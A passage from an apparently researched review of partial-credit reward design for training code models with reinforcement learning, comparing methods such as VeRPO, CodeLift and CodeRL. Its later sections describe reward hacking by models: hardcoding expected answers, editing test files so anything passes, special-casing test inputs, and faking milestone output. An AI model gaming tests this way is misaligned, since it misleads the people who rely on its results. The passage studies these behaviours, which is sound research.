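Partial credit accounts for somewhat less than six of the nearly nine points that VeRPO gained over ordinary GRPO. With partial credit removed, VeRPO still scored 34.68%, about three points above ordinary GRPO. That version differs from GRPO in its discount for later attempts and in not dividing by σ.

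Computing the weights takes about a tenth of a second per training step. The weights also reduced the share of groups that gave no signal because their rewards were all identical. That share was 60 to 70% with the binary reward and under 25% for most of the run with VeRPO.

The difference between one attempt and four fits the argument for partial credit. When a model revises its own program, test results can show which revision helped, even if none solves the problem. A single attempt provides less information, and the gain is correspondingly modest.

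### Partial credit first, full success later

Another way to use partial credit is to drop it once the model no longer needs it. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried this on tasks that their starting model could not solve at all. They took the tasks from DELTA, a benchmark of artificial programming problems they built to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something new or only makes existing skills more reliable.

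Sun and colleagues based some of DELTA's problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language so that no model could have seen solutions in its training data. A program in this language can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and choose its next step according to the colour at the front. In the HAS family of tasks, the program must accept robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours and reject the rest.

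The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the HAS test tasks in 128 tries each. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 other HAS tasks with GRPO, using 48 tasks per step and 16 programs per task. They compared three rewards:

- **Binary reward throughout.** No program passed every test, so the model learned nothing.
- **Pass rate throughout.** The pass rate rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps. Fewer than one program in 10,000 was fully correct.
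- **Pass rate, then binary reward.** For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were correct. Then the success rate shot up, and the model ended up solving nearly every task.

Researchers call such a sudden jump after a long plateau grokking. The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why the switch could help. Each step produces 768 programs, so if one program in a thousand is correct, most steps include a correct one. Under the binary reward, a single success among 16 programs gets an advantage of +3.87, while each failure gets −0.26. Under the pass rate, near misses earn almost as much as the correct program, which can reduce its advantage. Training on the pass rate can make success possible, and the binary reward can then reinforce it strongly.

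A short warm-up also helped on another Manufactoria family, whose tasks the model could occasionally solve from the start. Training with the pass rate as the reward for 100 steps and then switching to the binary reward gave faster and steadier progress than using the binary reward alone.

On a harder family called PREPEND, partial credit raised the pass rate only a little before it levelled off, and no program ever passed every test. Another way to get a model started is to train it on easier families first. Sun and colleagues got the model to master HAS this way, but only when the intermediate family resembled HAS. Practice in matching patterns of colours worked, but practice in reading the colours as binary numbers did not, although it was about equally difficult. Partial credit has the advantage of not requiring a suitable set of easier tasks.

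### Software projects, where most tests already pass

The imbalance between easy and hard tests becomes extreme when an agent changes an existing project. Fail-to-pass tests check the requested change and fail until the agent makes it. Pass-to-pass tests check features that already work and should keep working, and they are usually far more numerous. If a task has three fail-to-pass tests and 97 pass-to-pass tests, an agent that does nothing gets a pass rate of 0.97, while an agent that makes the whole change but breaks ten existing tests gets 0.90.

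Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, compared several rewards on tasks of this kind. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 4,455 Python tasks, with eight rollouts per task, and varied only the reward and the method of assigning credit. With the plain pass rate as the reward, the model soon became worse than it had been before training, and they stopped the run. Performance also declined when the reward used fixed difficulty weights.

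The rewards explain much of this. When Xu and colleagues scored a set of patches (proposed changes to the code) by pass rate, the average penalty for breaking things was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. In the run that used the pass rate, 58% of the positive advantage went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged, which trained the model to avoid risky changes.

Their own method, CodeLift, groups tests that give identical results on all eight patches, on the assumption that they probably check the same thing. It also counts patches with identical results only once. Each test group's weight is proportional to the share of distinct patches that fail it, so tests that every patch passes get no weight. The weights add up to 1.

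One example involves pandas, a Python library for working with data. The task was to add warnings when someone uses any of three outdated internal classes, remove those classes from a public list, and keep an existing function working. Three tests check the warnings, one checks the list, one checks the function, and four others pass on every patch. Patch A adds the warnings but gets the other two parts wrong, while Patch B gets only those two parts right. Patch A has the higher pass rate, with seven of nine tests passed against six for Patch B. CodeLift gives the warnings a weight of 0.375, the list 0.375 and the function 0.25, so Patch A earns 0.375 and Patch B earns 0.625.

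CodeLift also gives credit for work in progress. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, CodeLift saves the current version of the code and later scores it with the same hidden tests and weights as the final patch. In one case, an agent fixed a bug in the NumPy library with its first edit, then rewrote the code and broke it again. CodeLift rewarded the fix and penalised the rewrite, whereas scoring only the final patch would have discouraged both.

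Xu and colleagues tested the models on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 266 from SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks more often require changes to several files. The balanced pass rate in the table is the harmonic mean of the pass rates on the two kinds of tests, so an agent that does nothing scores zero.

| Reward | Verified, pass@1 (%) | Pro, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.00 | 12.17 |
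| Binary | 34.63 | 16.54 |
| Balanced pass rate | 34.45 | 16.92 |
| Balanced pass rate, plus credit for work in progress | 35.55 | 19.36 |
| VeRPO, adapted to software projects | 34.45 | 19.50 |
| CodeLift's weights only | 35.83 | 19.88 |
| CodeLift | 38.30 | 20.16 |

Correcting the balance between old and new tests prevented the collapse but didn't beat the binary reward by a meaningful margin. CodeLift's weights helped mainly on Pro, and credit for work in progress helped mainly on Verified. The full method's advantage over the binary reward on Verified has a 95% interval of 2.1 to 5.3 points. This interval accounts for the choice of test tasks but not for differences between training runs, because Xu and colleagues trained this model only once with each reward. The weights alone gained only 1.2 points on Verified, which another run could reverse. With a different model and training set,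 CodeLift again did better than the binary reward on both benchmarks, with either RLOO or GRPO.

Mehta and colleagues dealt with existing features more simply. Their reward is the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that the agent passes, but it drops to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. An agent that passes three of twelve fail-to-pass tests earns 0.25, but one that passes all twelve and breaks an existing feature earns nothing, so adding features can't make up for damage. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks. For tasks with no pass-to-pass tests, the reward was just the fraction. The model improved on all six benchmarks they tried, including a rise from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. This shows that partial credit can work in a very large model, but they did only one training run, so we can't tell whether a binary reward would have worked as well.

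Their tasks also suit partial credit unusually well. Experts wrote them so that each requirement has its own tests, which is rare in contest problems, so passing a quarter of the tests likely means finishing about a quarter of the job.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Li and colleagues found no lasting benefit from partial credit. Other experiments found benefits ranging from a modest improvement to near-perfect success where training without partial credit failed completely. Differences in what the experiments tested explain much of this conflict.

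| Experiment | Could the starting model solve the tasks? | Plain pass rate compared with binary | Best partial-credit design compared with binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Many of them | About equal on pass@1 | About equal |
| *Beyond Binary*, Codeforces | Some of them | 29.4% against 31.6% | 40.4% against 31.6% |
| Sun and colleagues, HAS tasks | None | Both near zero | Nearly 100% against zero |
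| Xu and colleagues, Verified | Some of them | Training collapsed | 38.3% against 34.6% |
| *RefineRL*, LiveCodeBench | Many of them | Not tested | 70.4% against 64.2% |

None of these experiments showed a clear benefit in final performance from the plain pass rate. Even the simplest form of partial credit in *RefineRL*, the apparent exception, differs from the plain pass rate because it stops counting at the first failed test. A program that fails the third of ten tests gets credit for two, even if it passes the other seven. *RefineRL* got its best result by squaring the fraction of tests passed before the first failure, so a program that first fails on the sixth of ten tests earns 0.25 and one that first fails on the tenth earns 0.81. If a suite starts with simple inputs and ends with difficult ones, this rule works much like MiMo's strict scheme. The binary reward was also a weak point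 of comparison in this experiment, since it raised the starting model's score by less than two points.

How much partial credit helps depends heavily on the starting model's ability. If the model sometimes solves a task, partial credit mostly speeds up the early stages of training. If it never does, the binary reward is the same for every attempt, so the model can't learn from it. This explains why Sun and colleagues needed a warm-up on HAS, while Li and colleagues' two-stage schedule made little difference to their overall results.

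It doesn't explain everything, because Li and colleagues' model also never solved hundreds of problems, and partial credit rarely helped with those. The mix of tasks may be the reason. All HAS tasks ask for the same kind of program with a different sequence of colours, so progress on one carries over to the rest. The HAS model went through its training set about 29 times during the long plateau alone. Li and colleagues used thousands of different contest problems and went through them about 14 times in the whole run. Sun and colleagues warn that in large mixed collections, a model may not train on any one type of hard problem often enough to make such a breakthrough.

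The methods also differ in how they weight tests. Xu and colleagues tested a version whose weights stayed fixed throughout training, with a hard test counting at most three times as much as an easy one. VeRPO and CodeLift recalculate their weights from each new group of programs. They can give a hard test many times the weight of an easy one and reduce that weight once the model has learned to pass it. Both did better than fixed weights or the plain pass rate.

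A separate reward for full success helps but may not be essential. It raised VeRPO's Codeforces score by almost three points, but CodeLift beat the binary reward without one. Under both methods, a correct program always earns at least as much partial credit as any failed program in its group, so the extra reward widens an existing lead.

The weighted methods also did best in the papers that introduced them, but those researchers had every reason to get them working well. Xu and colleagues' test of VeRPO is closer to an independent one, although they had to adapt the method to a different kind of task. VeRPO matched the binary reward on Verified and beat it by three points on Pro.

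## Penalties for broken code and credit for code that runs

If every program in a group fails every test, they all have a pass rate of zero, which gives the model no more to learn from than the binary reward does. Reweighting the tests doesn't help, because no program passed any. Designers can still grade these failures by how far each program got. Some don't parse, some crash while running, some finish without printing anything, and some print a wrong answer.

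A syntax penalty lowers the reward for code that doesn't parse, and a runtime penalty lowers it for code that crashes. Giving credit for code that runs has the same effect, because only the differences between rewards matter. For example, rewards of −1 for broken code, −0.3 for a wrong answer and 1 for success are equivalent to 0, 0.7 and 2.

### CodeRL and its successors

*CodeRL* (2022), an early system for training a general-purpose code model on test results, used four values:

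| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1.0 |
| Crashes | −0.6 |
| Runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 |

*CodeRL* scored each sampled program by its reward minus that of a baseline program, which the model wrote by always picking its most probable next token. If the baseline crashes (−0.6) and the sampled program only fails a test (−0.3), the difference is +0.3, and training makes the wrong program more likely. This was deliberate, since it lets the model explore imperfect programs as long as they beat the baseline. *CodeRL* also trained a second network to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and used its predictions to spread the credit over individual tokens. Blaming every token equally is crude, because one misplaced space can break a Python program.

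*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain et al., 2023) introduced PPOCoder, which kept the four reward values but trained with PPO. For tasks without tests, the reward was +1 for code that compiled and −1 for code that didn't. PPOCoder also added two scores for similarity to a reference solution, one for the code's structure and one for how data moves through it, and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

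*RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applies a penalty of −0.3 only to the tokens on the line where the error occurs, when the error message identifies one. It multiplies this penalty by the length of the program divided by the length of the line, so each token on a ten-token line in a 200-token program gets 20 times the penalty. It penalizes the whole program for timeouts and runaway recursion, but doesn't penalize indentation errors because their source is hard to locate. A third term, −0.3 + 1.3 × the pass rate, gives credit for individual tests.

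These refinements had small effects. On the 5,000 test problems of APPS, a collection of programming problems, a model with 770 million weights had a pass@1 of 1.30% after training on example solutions alone. This rose to 1.37% with the four values, 1.41% with the line penalty as well, and 1.45% with all three terms. Varying the line penalty from −0.1 to −0.5 hardly mattered, as pass@1 stayed between 1.36% and 1.40%. When Liu and colleagues sorted a larger model's programs by outcome, they found fewer broken programs than before training, but many of the repaired ones now ran and gave wrong answers. They concluded that the method fixes syntax and runtime errors more easily than faulty logic.

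According to *Beyond Binary*, DeepSeek-R1 then combined large-scale reinforcement learning with long written reasoning, and later methods let a model revise its program over several attempts. Many of the projects that followed, including DeepCoder, reward only test results. Rewards that vary by type of failure are still used mostly where many attempts fail. *RLPF* (2026), which trains models to write fast programs, gives −0.05 if it can't find a program in the answer, 0 for code that doesn't compile, 0.05 for a crash and 0.10 for a wrong output. This scale is meant to keep the reward from being too sparse on hard systems tasks, where most early attempts fail.

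### What a penalty does inside a group

If one of four programs has a syntax error and the other three give wrong answers, CodeRL's scale assigns them rewards of −1, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3, for a mean of −0.475. Each wrong program's reward is 0.175 above the mean, so it gets a positive advantage even though it doesn't solve the task. The table gives the GRPO advantages for this group and three others.

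| Group | Correct program | Wrong answer | Syntax error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 broken | – | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 wrong | – | 0 | – |
| 1 correct, 3 wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | – |
| 1 correct, 3 wrong, 4 broken | +2.29 | +0.29 | −0.79 |

In the last group, half the programs are broken, and wrong answers get a positive advantage even though the group also contains a correct program. Under the binary reward, the wrong answers would get an advantage of −0.38.

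Once every program parses and runs, the penalty has no effect, and a mix of correct and wrong programs gets the same advantages as it would from a binary reward. So these terms lose their effect as the model improves, unlike the plain pass rate. They also don't distinguish one wrong answer from another, so all three in the first group get the same advantage, whether they are one character from a solution or unrelated to the task.

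In a GRPO group with only two kinds of outcome, small values like those in *RLPF* have the same effect as larger ones, because GRPO divides by σ. Replacing −1 and −0.3 in the first group with 0 and 0.10 leaves the advantages at −1.73 and +0.58. Small values matter once the group contains a correct program, because they keep the failures' rewards close together and far below the correct program's.

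### SecureCodeRL and scheduled partial credit

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, designed a more generous scale after looking at how open models fail on contest-style problems. About 60% of the failures printed a wrong answer, and about 25% printed nothing. Some of the silent programs had computed a value and only lacked the line to print it. The functional part of the reward goes up in stages:

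| Stage reached | Functional reward |
|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 |
| Parses | 0.2 |
| Runs without crashing | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

A program that prints any output and passes no tests scores 0.6 out of 1. With ten tests, each one passed adds 0.04, so printing a line is worth as much as passing five tests. The full reward is 0.6 times this score plus 0.4 times a security score from Bandit, a static analyser that looks for risky Python. A harmless program that prints nonsense therefore gets 0.36 + 0.4 = 0.76.

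Sijwali and Saha trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and tested each version on 20 prompts. Before reinforcement learning, 45% of its programs parsed. That share fell to 15% and 25% in two PPO runs from this starting point, then reached 60% in a run that continued from the first. The continued run also produced the only program that passed any test, so its reported success rate of 5% reflects one program out of 20. Sijwali and Saha call the experiment a pilot and say it still needs, among other things, a comparison between binary and staged rewards.

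*Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models*, presented at the LCTES conference in June 2026, tested a schedule that starts with the binary reward and then switches to partial credit. The resulting model wrote programs with valid syntax for 63% of 100 prompts and programs that passed at least one test for 9%. PPO with the binary reward did worse than the model it started from, and training with partial credit from scratch reached only 27% valid syntax.

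The two papers look like versions of one project, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. They have the same two authors, base model, problem collection and reward stages, and similar rates of valid syntax (60% and 25% in the first, 63% and 27% in the second). Even with 100 prompts, a rate of 9% has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 16%. Passing at least one test also shows little about correctness, since a program that returns a constant can do it by luck.

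It is also odd that partial credit did so badly on its own. If the staged reward helps a weak model get started, it should help most at the beginning, which is when Sun and colleagues used the pass rate in their warm-up. In *SecureCodeRL*, the order was reversed. The resumed run had also had more training than the run it started from, which could account for some of the improvement.

### Robot programs that would not run

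In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, a short paper listed at ICML, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write Python programs for a service robot. The reward gives a weight of 0.1 to valid syntax, 0.1 to a static analyser and 0.8 to a simulator that checks whether the robot could carry out the program. Where possible, the software assigns a reward or penalty to the tokens responsible. They tested the model on 80 tasks.

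| Outcome | 1.5B, before training | 1.5B, after training | 7B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python error | 77 | 11 | 5 |
| Impossible in the simulator | 3 | 28 | 19 |
| Ran but did not do the task | 0 | 27 | 26 |
| Success | 0 | 14 | 30 |

Most of this large change is in the first row. Training removed 66 Python errors but added only 14 successes. The other 52 programs failed at a later stage instead, much as in the RLTF experiments. For comparison, the last column shows a larger model from the same family, which had none of this training but made fewer Python errors and solved twice as many tasks.

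The same framework, with a weight of 0.7 on unit tests, raised pass@1 on a set of basic Python problems from 46.0% to 65.3%. Neither experiment removed one reward term at a time, so the syntax term's contribution is unknown. The simulator also gives feedback only on programs that run, which encourages working Python even without a separate syntax reward. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues acknowledge the missing comparisons and a length bias in their rewards that they have not yet corrected.

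### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning has an older theory of when extra rewards are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising a state s is. For a language model, the state is the task plus everything written so far. Whenever the system moves from state s to state s′, it gets an extra reward of

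F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less, but language-model training usually uses γ = 1. With that setting, moving to a more promising state earns a reward, and moving back brings an equal penalty.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policies are best, however badly the designer chose Φ. They also proved that no other form of added reward is safe in general. Any other addition can make a worse policy come out on top unless the designer knows something more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is harmless too.)

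The proof for tasks that end is short. Add up the extra rewards over N steps and nearly everything cancels:

total extra reward = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every attempt at a task, but different programs end in different states, so the final potential Φ(s_N) can change which program gets the highest total. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no real reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 1 and a starting potential of 0, the totals are 110 and 1,000, so the system learns to prefer the ending with no real reward. To keep the guarantee, the potential has to be zero wherever an attempt ends.

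Suppose a coding agent writes three versions of a program. The first doesn't parse, the second parses, and the third runs but gives a wrong answer. If their potentials are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the agent gains 0.2 for the second version and 0.2 for the third, then loses 0.4 when it stops, so the failed attempt earns nothing overall. On SecureCodeRL's scale, it would keep 0.4, or 0.6 if the program printed something. A reward that the agent keeps for the finished program is a final potential that is never subtracted, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Giving this reward only once doesn't solve the problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time milestone bonus can still change which course of action scores best.

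Proper potentials would have no effect on code generation in standard GRPO, which uses only each program's total reward. A proper potential changes that total by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), for every program in the group, and subtracting the group mean removes the change. It can help only if the algorithm gives separate credit to separate parts of the program.

*IR4RL* (2026) uses potential-based reward shaping for models that write code to reproduce an image. It renders the unfinished code along the way and uses the results as potentials, Φ. If R is the final reward, the reward still to come after token t is R − Φ(s_t), so training scores each continuation relative to how good the program already was. *IR4RL* also notes that the guarantee is lost under a common setting in PPO-style training that makes nearby rewards count for more than distant ones, because the potentials no longer cancel.

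### Which program comes out on top

A reward term can fall outside the guarantee without being harmful. CodeRL's penalties fall outside it too, but they only change how failed programs rank against each other. Every correct program still earns 1.0, and every failed one earns less than zero. The functional part of SecureCodeRL's reward also changes only the ranking among failures, because a program has to pass every test to reach 1. If the model can learn to solve a task every time, doing so is still the best policy under either reward.

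Other reward terms can rank a wrong program above a correct one. PPOCoder adds two scores, each from 0 to 1, for resemblance to a reference program. A wrong program that shares 90% of the reference's structure and data flow earns −0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.5, while a correct program that uses another method and shares only 20% of each earns 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. SecureCodeRL's security term can do the same. A correct program with a security score of 0.3 earns 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72, less than the 0.76 that harmless nonsense earns. Some designers may want that ordering for dangerous code, but they should choose it deliberately.

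Even a reward term that only reorders failures can change which policy scores higher while the model is still learning. Suppose one policy solves a task with probability p and otherwise crashes, while another always prints a wrong answer and passes no tests. Under a binary reward, the first policy scores higher whenever p is above zero. On CodeRL's scale, it scores higher only if p is above 19%, and on SecureCodeRL's functional scale, only if p is above 50%. A model that solves a hard problem 40% of the time would score better on SecureCodeRL's scale by always printing a wrong answer. The gap between the best failure and full success therefore matters much more than the exact penalties below it.

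*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) keeps that gap wide. Its programs train machine-learning models, and a program that fails completely gets −10. Each milestone it reaches, such as loading the data or training the model, adds 0.1. With five milestones, a failed program gets at most about −9.5.

### Where these terms help

Failure scales help most when a large share of programs fail to parse or run. That share varies with the model and the programming language. In the tests behind *SecureCodeRL*, 83% of the programs from a 6.7-billion-parameter model parsed, compared with 20% from a 7-billion-parameter model. Only 14% of the first model's programs passed every test, and most of the rest parsed but didn't work, so syntax penalties could address about a fifth of its failures.

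Models that write good Python can run into the problem again in unfamiliar languages. In *The Interpreter as Teacher*, Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights to solve school arithmetic problems in Prolog, a logic-programming language that is rare in training data. Their reward is 1 for a correct result, −1 for a wrong one, −0.5 for a syntax error and −0.1 for a program that times out or returns nothing. With this reward and standard GRPO, the largest model's pass@4 rose only from 63.7% to 66.7%. It reached 88.2% after the team removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model and added a reward for reasoning of a certain length. In Lisp, which was more familiar to the model, the original setup raised pass@4 from 57.2% to 87.0%. Feedback from running the code was clearly useful, but the experiments never varied the values for different failures,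 so they don't show that penalizing some failures more than others helped.

For the weakest models, a worked example in the prompt may help more than a syntax penalty, which can't help if no attempt ever parses. The smallest Prolog model solved nothing until its prompt included one worked solution, after which it reached 13%.

### What they invite

In several experiments, models met the easy condition and neglected the task. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) trained a model to write small web apps and, in one run, based the reward only on the results of a compiler and a static analyser. The share of apps that compiled rose to about 74%, but the apps showed a blank page. In one sample, the model wrote a plausible heading and a few input fields, followed by repeated, meaningless tokens.

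*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) found something similar when it rewarded repairs only for compiling. The compile rate jumped early and then declined, while the share of repairs that both compiled and were correct stayed flat or fell slightly. In *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026) trained two models with about a billion weights or fewer. With static-analysis penalties alone, the models tended to write shorter programs, which have fewer places for faults, but the share of correct programs did not reliably rise.

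None of these three rewards included correctness. Adding it helped in the two experiments that included it. Skopin and Kotelnikov got more stable results by combining tests and penalties, and the repair model improved steadily once its reward covered what the code did. The flat reward in *Agnostics* is a more relevant warning for failure scales, because it went wrong even when combined with a reward for correct programs.

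The reward tables also make other shortcuts possible, though these experiments don't report them. A model could wrap its whole program in code that catches every exception, Python's name for a runtime error. The program would then fail without crashing, which would raise the reward from −0.6 to −0.3 on CodeRL's scale. On SecureCodeRL's scale, catching the exception and printing a zero would raise it from 0.2 to 0.6. *X-Coder*, which rewards the pass rate, reports similar filler answers in four of 700 programs, which printed a constant or a degenerate guess. Nobody has shown that SecureCodeRL's reward for printing output makes such answers more common.

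The Prolog reward, oddly, is −0.1 for a program that never finishes but −1 for a wrong answer. A right answer scores 1, so a model whose answers are right with probability p and otherwise wrong averages 2p − 1, which is worse than −0.1 whenever p is below 45%. On problems that hard, an endless loop would score higher on average than trying to answer. Pennino and colleagues don't report any model doing this, though they did see smaller models write the final number straight into the program.

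## Does partial credit lead to gaming?

Critics say partial credit rewards unproductive programs, meaning honest attempts that pass many tests but can't be turned into a solution. They also say it teaches gaming, such as writing the expected answers into the program. These two claims are easy to confuse. A program that is too slow for large inputs may be a dead end, but it is still an attempt to solve the task, unlike one that recognises test inputs.

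Li and colleagues found good evidence for the claim about unproductive programs, since dead-end programs often had a higher pass rate than programs that needed only a small fix. Their results are of little use for judging gaming, because they counted programs fitted to the tests in the same category as slow programs and programs with a different algorithm. A reward can also mislead without any gaming. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) treats full correctness as the true goal and partial credit as one possible stand-in for it. The binary reward is also a stand-in, because a test suite checks only some of the possible inputs.

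### What a stored answer earns

With m tests, each stored answer raises the pass-rate reward by 1/m, whereas the binary reward does not increase until the program passes every test.

Models can game tests in other ways. The table shows what several shortcuts would earn on a task with 15 tests, three of which appear in the task description.

| Shortcut | Pass-rate reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
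| Store the answers to the three public tests | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always print the same answer, which is right for six tests | 0.4 | 0 |
| Store all 15 answers | 1 | 1 |
| Change the tests so that anything passes | 1 | 1 |
| Find an existing solution and copy it | 1 | 1 |

The binary reward gives nothing for the first two shortcuts and full marks for the rest.

GRPO can give a program with a tiny reward a large advantage. Suppose a task is too hard for the model, so seven of eight programs pass no tests, and the eighth passes one by hardcoding that test's answer. The eighth program earns only 0.067, but after division by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, its advantage is +2.65. A correct program would get the same advantage under the binary reward if it were the only success in its group. With RLOO, the hardcoded program would get an advantage of 0.067 and the correct program an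 advantage of 1.

Partial credit can also discourage gaming. If the other seven programs are honest attempts that pass about half the tests, the program with three stored answers gets the lowest reward in the group, so training makes it less likely. Under the binary reward, all eight would get zero. Training therefore reinforces storing a few answers mainly when honest attempts pass almost no tests, which is also when designers most want partial credit.

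A shortcut that passes the whole suite earns 1 under either reward. A genuine attempt that passes 14 of 15 tests earns a full point less under the binary reward, but only 0.067 less under the pass rate. If the rest of the group are such near misses, the binary reward would reinforce the shortcut much more strongly with RLOO, while with GRPO the shortcut's advantage would be the same under both rewards. These calculations can't show which reward leads to more gaming, because that depends on which shortcuts the model can find.

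### How often tests accept wrong code

A binary reward offers little protection against gaming if wrong programs can easily pass the whole suite. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often this happens on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two Python projects. For each task, an attacking model saw the issue, its tests, and the start of the known correct patch, then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks (22.4%). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs.

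A patch that passes the tests might be correct after all, so Rajan compared each one with the reference patch in two steps:

1. Software compared the changed lines, ignoring differences such as spacing and comments, and rejected copies of the reference patch.
2. For the rest, another model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. A patch counted as wrong if any result differed from the reference patch's result.

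Without this check, Sonnet 4's rate would have been 28.6%, because its only passing patches on three tasks were the correct fix. The check mattered more when Sonnet 5.5 didn't see the reference patch, because 31% of its passing patches then matched the reference.

The check can overcount errors, because two correct patches can behave differently on an input that the issue never mentions. Counting only differences on inputs described in the issue lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The check can also miss real errors, since a script may have only a dozen inputs. The attacker also had the reference patch, which a model in training wouldn't have. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%.

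These figures show what the tests allow when a model is looking for gaps. To see what models write when nobody asks them to cheat, Rajan used a public set of 5,016 attempts, all of which had passed the tests. Other researchers had trained a coding model on them. Rajan could compare 873 of the attempts with the reference, and 19.4% of those gave a different result on an input described in the issue. A model reviewed the ones that differed and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 others as wrong. No person labelled any of the cases.

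Some of the wrong fixes gamed the tests. One patch, for example, special-cased the exact path used in a test. Others were just incomplete, including one that loaded 400 of the 589 components it should have. A binary reward would have given all of them full credit. In two other training sets, Rajan found rates of 5.4% and 2.3%.

### Training on leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether such gaps harm training. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with about three tests each, and an expanded version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 250 tasks, using the original tests in one set of runs and only the extra tests in the other. In both sets, a program earned the reward only if it passed every test used in that set. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, and Zhang registered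 the main comparison in advance.

The models trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher on 292 new tasks (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Two other small models also showed no loss as large as 1.5 points, the limit Zhang had set beforehand.

The original tests rewarded some wrong programs. Around 9% of the programs that passed them failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and found that 48% were wrong, while the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests, so correct programs got none of the positive advantage.

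Even so, Zhang found no sign of gaming. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong didn't grow during training, and the models had already made the same kinds of mistakes before training. The largest cluster contained 55 wrong programs, and no two were the same. If the model had learned a single trick, there would probably have been more repetition.

This is reassuring about small models and short training runs, but a larger model trained for longer might still find gaps and learn to use them. Neither reward gave partial credit, so the experiment also shows that wrong programs can be rewarded without it.

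### Gaming in models trained with partial credit

*X-Coder* looked for gaming in a model trained with the pass rate as its reward. The team read 700 of the model's programs, four for each of 175 contest problems, and found gaming patterns in 60. Of these, 56 stored the sample inputs and outputs from the problem description, and the other four were the filler answers mentioned earlier. All but one of the 60 failed every hidden test, and the exception also contained a correct general solution.

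The 8% of programs that store sample answers show the behaviour the DeepCoder team wanted to avoid. However, *X-Coder* does not report how often this happened before reinforcement learning, or how often it happens in a model trained with a binary reward. So the partial credit may have caused the gaming, or the model may have learned it from the solutions it imitated earlier.

*Agnostics* comes closer to a comparison. Its developers tried giving credit to programs that passed only the public tests, and found that models were very likely to exploit this. Some models stored the public answers and called the result a draft. The developers went back to a binary reward. They didn't report how often the gaming occurred under either reward. Credit for public tests alone is also easier to exploit than a pass rate that includes hidden tests.

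Partial credit for milestones can also be gamed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, a program earns credit for printing certain messages, such as confirmation that it has loaded the data. The agent in training could print these messages without doing the work, so a separate copy of the model adds the print statements instead.

### Gaming in models trained with a binary reward

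Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an environment where they could measure gaming exactly. The model must combine a list of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and it can edit both the solution file and the test file. The reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it doesn't, plus a basic reward for formatting. A separate check, not used in training, compares the answer with the original numbers and target. An answer that passes the test but fails this check counts as gaming.

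When the team trained eight models in this environment, two learned to game the test and the other six improved at the task. The team then trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that had gamed it. During the reinforcement learning that followed, most of the models that hadn't gamed the test before began to do so within 100 steps. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gamed it in 96% of its final answers, although the rate for a Llama model of similar size stayed near zero.

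Further experiments kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained gaming. Gaming generally appeared earlier with a share of 10% or 20% than with 5%. The reward was the same each time, so a model's earlier training matters too.

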